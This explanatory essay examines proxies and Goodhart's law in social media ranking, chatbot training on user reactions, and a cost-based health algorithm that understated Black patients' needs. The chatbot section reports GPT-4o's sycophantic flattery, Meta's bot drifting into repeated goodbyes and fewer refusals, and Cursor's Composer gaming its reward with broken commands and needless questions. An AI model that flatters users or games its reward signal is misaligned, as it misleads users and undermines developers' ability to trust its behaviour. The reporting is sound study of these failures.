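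Suppose that nothing on the platform is tempting (p = 0) and the company finds content that holds the reflective self's interest longer, which raises q from 0.8 to 5/6. Visits grow from five items to six, as in the second row of the table, but the net benefit rises from 5 to 6 instead of falling to 4. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell these two changes apart.

Temptation can be beneficial in the model. If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, the net benefit rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, then falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.9. The paper compares some content to potato chips and some to salad.

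The model shows that a well-meaning company could harm its users by trusting engagement, but not that any company has done so. It also assumes that people foresee how long they will get stuck. People who underestimate this would keep visiting even though they lost more than they gained, which is worse than any outcome in the table. Treating the reflective self as the real one is also a value judgement, since people can be too hard on their own pleasures.

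### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law now covers any case where a measure becomes less reliable when people make it their target.

A simple case needs only a noisy measure. Let V be the true value of a post to a reader and U its engagement score, with U = V + e, where e is everything else that affects the score. Suppose that V and e are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. Among posts with score u, the average true value is then

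E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true value. If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, so posts with a score of 3 are worth 1.5 on average, and the other 1.5 is noise.

Choosing from more posts makes the overestimate larger. Among 1,000 posts, the highest score will be about 4.6, but the post that earned it will be worth about 2.3, and the best post would have been worth about 3.2. Among a million posts, the top score is about 6.9, the chosen post is worth about 3.4 and the best one about 4.9. As the number of posts grows, choosing by the proxy loses more of the available value, but the chosen posts still get better, so independent noise of this kind wastes an opportunity without doing harm.

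Harm is possible when whatever inflates the score also lowers the value, as anger might. If V and e have covariance c, the fraction becomes (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(e) + 2c). With invented values of Var(V) = 1, Var(e) = 4 and c = −1.5, it equals −0.25. A higher score then predicts a worse post, and posts with a score of 2 are worth −0.5 on average.

A proxy can also do harm by leaving something out, even if it measures everything else perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) analysed this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feed has ten places, with *a* of them going to entertaining posts and *b* to posts from friends. Readers value both, with diminishing returns, and the true value is √*a* + √*b*. The company measures only entertainment, √*a*.

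| Entertaining posts | Posts from friends | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The feed starts with too little entertainment, so the proxy and the true value rise together at first. Beyond five posts, each further gain in the proxy harms readers more than it helps them, and they end up worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can happen under fairly broad conditions when the things people value compete for limited resources and the proxy omits some of them. Early success is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to keep optimising the same proxy.

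### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Researchers have to ask people about the posts a real platform chose for them to find out whether engagement and preference diverge there. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did this in February 2023 with 806 American users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

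The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means the measure was higher in the engagement feed. The out-group is the other political side.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
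| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed. But users rated its tweets barely better than the latest ones from accounts they followed, and rated its political tweets worse. The comparison also helps answer the objection that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts, since the chronological feed showed only tweets from accounts they followed.

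Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. Hostility fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer tweets from the reader's out-group, and so less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. The third feed also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

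This part of the study was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets. About half of them came from the engagement feed, so the pool may have included few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Likes, reposts and replies

Some kinds of engagement may be better evidence of preference than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model then labelled the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. For each person, the researchers ranked the values twice, by importance to that person and by frequency in the posts, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 (opposite)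 to 1 (identical).

The average was 0.30 for posts by accounts that people followed and −0.15 for the values that the algorithm amplified from among those posts. The second average was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, but it was slightly positive for Republicans in a replication.

The researchers also found that likes and reposts agreed fairly well with users' values, with averages between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies did not, averaging −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. One explanation is that people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats reply to posts they object to, the algorithm could learn to show them more of those posts.

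Epstein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. They analysed 961 engagements from 149 people, and only 6.8% of those engagements were replies. If the hypothesis is right, X could fix part of the problem by changing a weight while still using implicit feedback.

### Experiments that changed the feed

A feed that people say they don't want could still leave them no worse off. Testing this requires an experiment that changes some people's feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being or affective polarisation,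 the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

People who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Switching it off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which lowered engagement but had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Because that experiment also removed an algorithm, it could have missed lasting effects of earlier exposure.

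The largest of these experiments tested alternatives to both kinds of feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 9,386 people install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. One group kept the normal ranking, and the other five each got a different "prosocial" version. For example, one version added news from reliable sources, and another promoted compassionate posts and demoted toxic ones.

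On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking was not the best available at holding attention. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the group shown extra news and a group shown posts challenging political stereotypes.

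The evidence that polarisation fell is fragile. The drop was 0.027 standard deviations on the main index and only just statistically significant, in a study with ten main outcomes. But the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that adopted these rankings might see larger effects.

These experiments give little evidence that engagement ranking makes people unhappy within a few months. They also don't show that it makes people happier, since those who engaged more were no happier for it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who stopped using social media altogether did not become less happy, and some became happier. This is hard to explain if time on a platform measures its benefit.

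### How YouTube and Facebook changed their proxies

Companies have found faults in their own proxies and replaced them. After a workshop with academics and staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected public evidence of this in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*.

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos to get clicks. A click on a misleading thumbnail counted as much as any other, even if the viewer gave up after five seconds, so YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back.

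Watch time doesn't measure whether viewers think they spent the time well, so YouTube also began surveying them about videos they had watched. In the company blog post *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), the engineer Cristos Goodrow explains that YouTube counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer the surveys, so the company trained a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given, and the ranking uses those predictions.

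In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Leaked documents described by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *The Wall Street Journal* show that the company measured these interactions with a points system in which a like earned one point, a reshare five and a substantial comment thirty. Comments take effort, so they seemed a good sign of meaningful contact, but people also write long comments when they are furious. Facebook's own researchers warned that the new formula was rewarding outrage. In 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

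Facebook had other evidence that engagement and preference diverge. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A 2020 internal analysis found that the posts that reached the most people were more likely than average to be rated "bad for the world" in surveys.

### Surveys and retention as alternatives

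Asking people what they want also has problems. Users may give the answer they think a researcher wants, or describe the person they would like to be. Their ratings can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with a 2025 update to its chatbot GPT-4o.

Survey answers are scarce too. At one platform in the workshop, models that predicted them had a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. The models also worked better for some topics and users than for others. Surveys have the advantage over clicks that a company can choose at random whom to ask. A small group of very active users produces most of the engagement, so a ranking trained on it mainly reflects their behaviour.

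Retention avoids some of these difficulties. People may click on impulse, but they have more chance to reflect before opening an app again next month. Cunningham and colleagues describe two experiments with opposite short-run and long-run results. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months. When Facebook removed some of its quality controls, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years.

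In both cases, a company that looked only at the first few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Companies usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before launching it, so they can easily miss such reversals. They also learn about retention too late to use it to rank individual posts. A company can use retention to set the weights in its formula, but that takes many large, long experiments, and the workshop participants had no agreed method for doing it.

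Retention also offers some support for engagement ranking. Several platforms have kept a random group of users on a chronological feed for months or years, and those users visited less and spent less time. If people come back more often to a feed ranked by predicted clicks, they may well be getting something they value from it.

They may also be getting less than they could. In the two-selves model, people return as long as a visit brings them any net benefit. The user in the third row of the table keeps coming back for a benefit of 1, although the same platform with less tempting content would have provided 5.

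## What happens when chatbots learn from users' reactions?

Chatbot companies can judge their products by users' behaviour, much as social media platforms do, with similar risks. Developers traditionally teach a language model which answers people want by paying annotators to compare answers under written guidelines. Users react to far more answers than annotators could read, and they know what they were asking for. But they also enjoy flattery, say thank you out of politeness and can't always tell whether an answer is right.

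### From a reaction to a reward

In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, a model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For an answer y to a prompt x, the simplest version changes the model's weights in proportion to

R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where R is the reward, π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving that answer, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. A positive reward makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

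Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses programmers' reactions to train a model that suggests code as they type. The reward depends on whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. The training method needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version and collect reactions to it before the next round of training.

Someone also has to choose the size of the rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average, so the model does best to show nothing when p is below one quarter. A larger penalty for rejected suggestions would raise that threshold.

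Developers need a rule for each kind of reaction. These are typical ones:

| Reaction | Typical rule | Explicit or implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up is good, down is bad | Explicit |
| Heart on a message | A heart is 1, no heart is 0 | Explicit when given, but the zeros are guesses |
| Follow-up message | Another model sorts it into praise, complaint or neither | Explicit in "that's wrong", implicit in a reworded request |
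| Edit to suggested code | The user's final version is the right answer | Implicit |
| Accepted or ignored suggestion | Pressing Tab is good, ten seconds without it is bad | Implicit |

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code completer on live reactions, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within ten seconds. This can misclassify a suggestion when the programmer has only stopped to answer the phone.

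Only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up, and those who do often have extreme opinions, according to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

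OpenAI's update combined several changes, including greater use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could do this. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and a flattering one scores 0.6. A reward based on users' reactions gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If this reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer totals 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. Two changes that each moved a weight of 0.2 to rewards like this would pass if tested separately, but together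 they would raise w to 0.4, enough for the flattering answer to score higher.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not establish how much any change contributed. It said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "likely" amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not explain how fresher data could have contributed. A shorter statement a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a test that removed one change at a time, so the episode is weaker evidence against training on thumbs ratings than its reputation suggests.

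The episode is better evidence about testing. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. But its A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they are unlikely to catch a model that has learned to earn good ratings by flattery.

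OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. It still considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and it did not promise to stop using them. In its earlier statement, it had said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

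### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of measurements that OpenAI's accounts lack. The researchers work at Meta, whose chatbot lets users press on a message to add a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with a heart went with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that getting people to give more hearts would bring them back, since people who like the chatbot may both give more hearts and be more likely to return.

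The researchers then trained a model to predict the chance of a heart from the conversation so far and the chatbot's reply. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts.

Next they used the predictions as a reward to train three versions of a chatbot. The weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same in all three, but the weight for hearts varied. The helpfulness scores came from a model trained on annotators' preferences. They tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

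| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 9.7% gain is only just statistically significant, and the true figure could be from about 1% to 19%. Safety scores fell slightly in both versions. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

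The goodbyes are a case of Goodhart's law. People often add a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Presumably this is mostly because those conversations had gone well and were ending anyway. In the notation used for the pneumonia patients, P(heart | bye) is high, but we can infer little from this about P(heart | do(bye)). The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

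Hearts also discouraged refusals. Users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing, even when it should, so the prediction model gave some proper refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. To limit the goodbyes, they suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation.

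They describe the smaller weight as a healthy balance. That may be right, but the live test counted hearts and did not measure whether people came back, which was the main reason for choosing hearts.

### What follow-up messages reveal

A user who asks for labels on a chart gives more specific feedback than one who clicks a heart without explaining what was good about the answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback like the chart request in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with GPT models that people could use for free if they shared their chats. LMSYS comes from a website where people test and compare models.

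Researchers checked every user message after the first in 108 conversations for feedback on the previous answer. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, they found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages they counted from the fifth turn onwards. Most feedback was negative, and praise was rare. Feedback was less common in the early turns of the LMSYS conversations, even though those came from an earlier study of feedback.

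These rates are high because the definition of negative feedback includes rewording a request or asking for missing information, as well as outright complaints. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4's labels for nearly 89,000 WildChat conversations, of which about 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. Complaints are much more common than praise in both studies.

Users can also praise a chatbot for the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues found requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In examples they read, users praised the model for going along with improper requests, and some users on LMSYS used praise to coax it into further harmful tasks. The researchers did not count how often this happened. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the clearest and most demanding on average, so much of the praise there was probably deserved. Refusals made up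 less than 3% of answers and were about equally common whether the feedback was positive or negative, so they explain few of the complaints.

The researchers then tested whether the feedback could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. In the other methods, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers for the small models to imitate. The table shows the results for training on WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

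| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Towards praised answers, away from criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, but written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

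Most of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model. Showing that model the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but did worse on WildBench than ignoring complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. Detection errors may also have contributed, since the model that picked out the feedback found only 36% of what the human annotators had marked, and 39% of what it flagged was wrong.

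Complaints can help on WildBench if the training uses them differently. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, Wang and colleagues gave the complaint to the model they were training, had it write a new answer, and trained it to prefer the new answer to the old one. This raised the WildBench score of a model with 7 billion weights from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that used praised answers as the examples to follow lowered the score to 37.9 after two rounds. Copying answers that users liked can therefore make a newer model worse, but the comparison doesn't prove that complaints are the better signal, because the methods differ in other ways and the praised answers came from older models.

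### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting messages into praise and complaint. Their method exploits the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has read the user's reply. It goes back to the original answer and compares how likely the model finds each word with and without that reply:

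Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

Here x is the conversation so far, yᵢ is the i-th word (or part of a word) in the answer, and o is the user's next message. Training makes words more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. The researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns to imitate what it would have written in hindsight.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a whole sentence and complains. Suppose the model first gave the word after "yes" a probability of 0.60, but only 0.06 once it had seen the complaint. Then A, the log of the new probability divided by the old one, is log(0.06/0.60) ≈ −2.3, and training discourages the extra word. If the user had moved on to an unrelated arithmetic problem instead, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and the model would hardly change.

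The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its results in mathematics, coding and general knowledge also improved slightly. When the model was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were smaller and the mathematics and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. A smaller model gained more on AlpacaEval, but its results in mathematics and coding got somewhat worse.

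The method also adapts quickly to a single user. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, judges preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the simulated user's taste reversed, the model's behaviour reversed too.

That speed is also a risk. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't tell well-meant reactions from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. And if a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, and the model tends to give in, the hindsight version will favour the mistake and training will probably reinforce it.

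### Coding assistants

Programmers have good reason to fix a bad suggestion, because they have to work with the resulting code. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used their corrections at the Chinese company Tencent. Its system records the text before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever is now between those two pieces of text as the right answer. A second model trims that answer to a sensible length and checks it for errors.

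Over five months of training and improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the model wasn't raising its acceptance rate simply by making only safe suggestions. Users outside the company also accepted more of its suggestions. Dong and colleagues concede that a programmer's final version may be a quick hack, which the model then learns.

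Cursor uses users' live reactions to retrain Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks, and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model also learned to game the reward. According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's post, it learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off editing by asking needless questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written.

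Meta's chatbot learned to ask fewer questions, while Cursor's model learned to ask more. Both changes may have had little to do with whether a question would have helped the user.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) studied 125,528 working sessions in which the company's senior engineers used a coding assistant. Another model labelled each of the engineers' reactions as positive, negative or neutral and, separately, labelled whether it was reasonable. If an engineer rejected work that followed the instructions exactly, the labels would be "negative" and "unreasonable". The labelling model had to quote the engineer's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

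The team compared three ways of training on these sessions. A model trained to imitate everything the assistant had done solved 54.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software. A model trained to make work the engineers approved of more likely and work they rejected less likely solved 59.8%. On an internal test, the scores were 14.8% and 28.1%. Giving rejected work slightly less weight during imitation helped a little, but leaving it out made the model worse, probably because a rejected session still contains a lot of competent work.

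The training formula uses only what the engineers expressed, so these gains don't show that the fairness labels are useful. The labels are also a model's estimates. Still, keeping the two judgements separate would let a developer check how much of the negative feedback is undeserved before training on it.

The Qwen Team calls users "the most faithful verifiers" and prefers to train on their reactions directly. It argues that a separate model of users' preferences, like the one Meta built to predict hearts, is a simplified copy that a stronger chatbot will learn to exploit.

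### When users can't see the result

The engineers could check the code by running it, but many chatbot users have no comparable check. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how small models change when they retrain every night on the day's apparent successes. The users were simulated, so Kongsilp knew whether each attempt had really succeeded.

In an online shopping task, models that learned from the true outcome raised their score from 13 to about 62 out of 100. Other models learned from a program that judged success by the users' reactions. In three of five runs, the program counted some users' polite surrender ("thank you so much for trying") as success. On the first night, the models in those runs learned from one to three failed attempts in which they had bought nothing, and they bought almost nothing from then on.

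Kongsilp then built a stricter program that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. Four of five models stayed close to the ideal for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, although Kongsilp could not establish that this caused the decline.

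Reading customers' reactions carefully did not help in a customer service task, because the customers could not see the company's database and sincerely thanked the agent after it had made the wrong booking or broken a rule. About 80% of the conversations that the program accepted as successes were failures. After learning from this feedback, the larger of the two models solved 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Learning from true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so bad feedback explains at most part of the drop. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The models were very small by current standards.

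Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave a job is in much the same position as those customers, because they may give bad advice a thumbs-up months before its consequences appear. Kongsilp suggests learning from later actions, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, which are less likely to be influenced by politeness. For most advice, though, the chatbot's developer never finds out what happened.

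## What happens when health care cost stands in for health need?

Hospitals learn more than chatbot companies do about what happens to the people they advise, but their most complete records are of what each patient's care cost, because they need them for billing. Developers have therefore often used cost as the label to identify the patients in greatest need. However, people can be very ill and still receive little care, which keeps their costs low.

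Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sells an algorithm that helps hospitals and insurers fill places in care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals try to offer them to the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, algorithms of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined Optum's algorithm without naming it, and KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* collects the press reports that identified Optum as the maker.

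### Equal scores, unequal illness

Outside researchers can seldom examine a commercial algorithm, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs and predictions of one, along with the patients' later records, from a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score every year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

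At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia.

The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the gap and is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve, because the researchers used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, and never brought in sicker White patients from below the threshold.

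### How an accurate forecast of cost misjudges health

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict a single label, the patient's total medical spending in the next. Race was not among the inputs.

It did this well. A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

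E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same average costs. In the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the number of chronic conditions differed between the two groups at the same score.

Both results are possible because the same illness can lead to different amounts of spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chronic condition leads to $1,000 of spending a year in group A and $700 in group B, and that the algorithm predicts spending perfectly. A patient in group A with seven conditions then gets a score of $7,000, while a patient in group B needs ten conditions, about 43% more, to get the same score. If the hospital admits everyone with a score of at least $7,000, it admits the patient in group A with seven conditions and turns away a patient in group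 B with nine, whose score is $6,300.

In the real data, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Average spending alone doesn't show this gap, because it was higher for Black patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540), who also had more chronic conditions (1.9 on average against 1.2). Dividing average spending by the average number of conditions gives about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. This calculation is crude, since care for healthy people costs money too, but the ratio is close to the one in the invented example.

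Lack of insurance can't explain the difference in this sample. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that some Black patients trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

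Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". If the algorithm in the invented example used only the number of conditions each patient had, and the groups were the same size, it would predict $850 per condition for everybody and rank patients fairly by illness. Adding last year's spending would improve its cost forecasts by revealing who gets less care, but it would also bring back the unfair ranking.

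### Three labels for the same patients

The researchers next trained three models of their own on the same patients and with the same methods, but with different labels. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile. The patients that the total-cost model ranked this high, for example, accounted for 16.5% of all spending.

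| Training label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients among those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, to 26.7%. The patients selected this way accounted for about a quarter less spending, so the change made the model less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients. The 26.7% is a better guide than the 46.5% to what a new label can do, because it comes from a model's forecasts.

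Doctors did little to correct the bias in the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score level but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. The paper describes this difference as doctors correcting a small part of the bias, but its test gives p = 0.83, so the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

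Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data, inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, but weaker evidence that patients would be better off, because the test counted chronic conditions and did not measure the programme's effect on patients.

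### The case for cost

An insurer setting aside money for next year needs a forecast of spending, so the original algorithm was right for this purpose. Adjusting its predictions to reflect unmet need would make the budget wrong.

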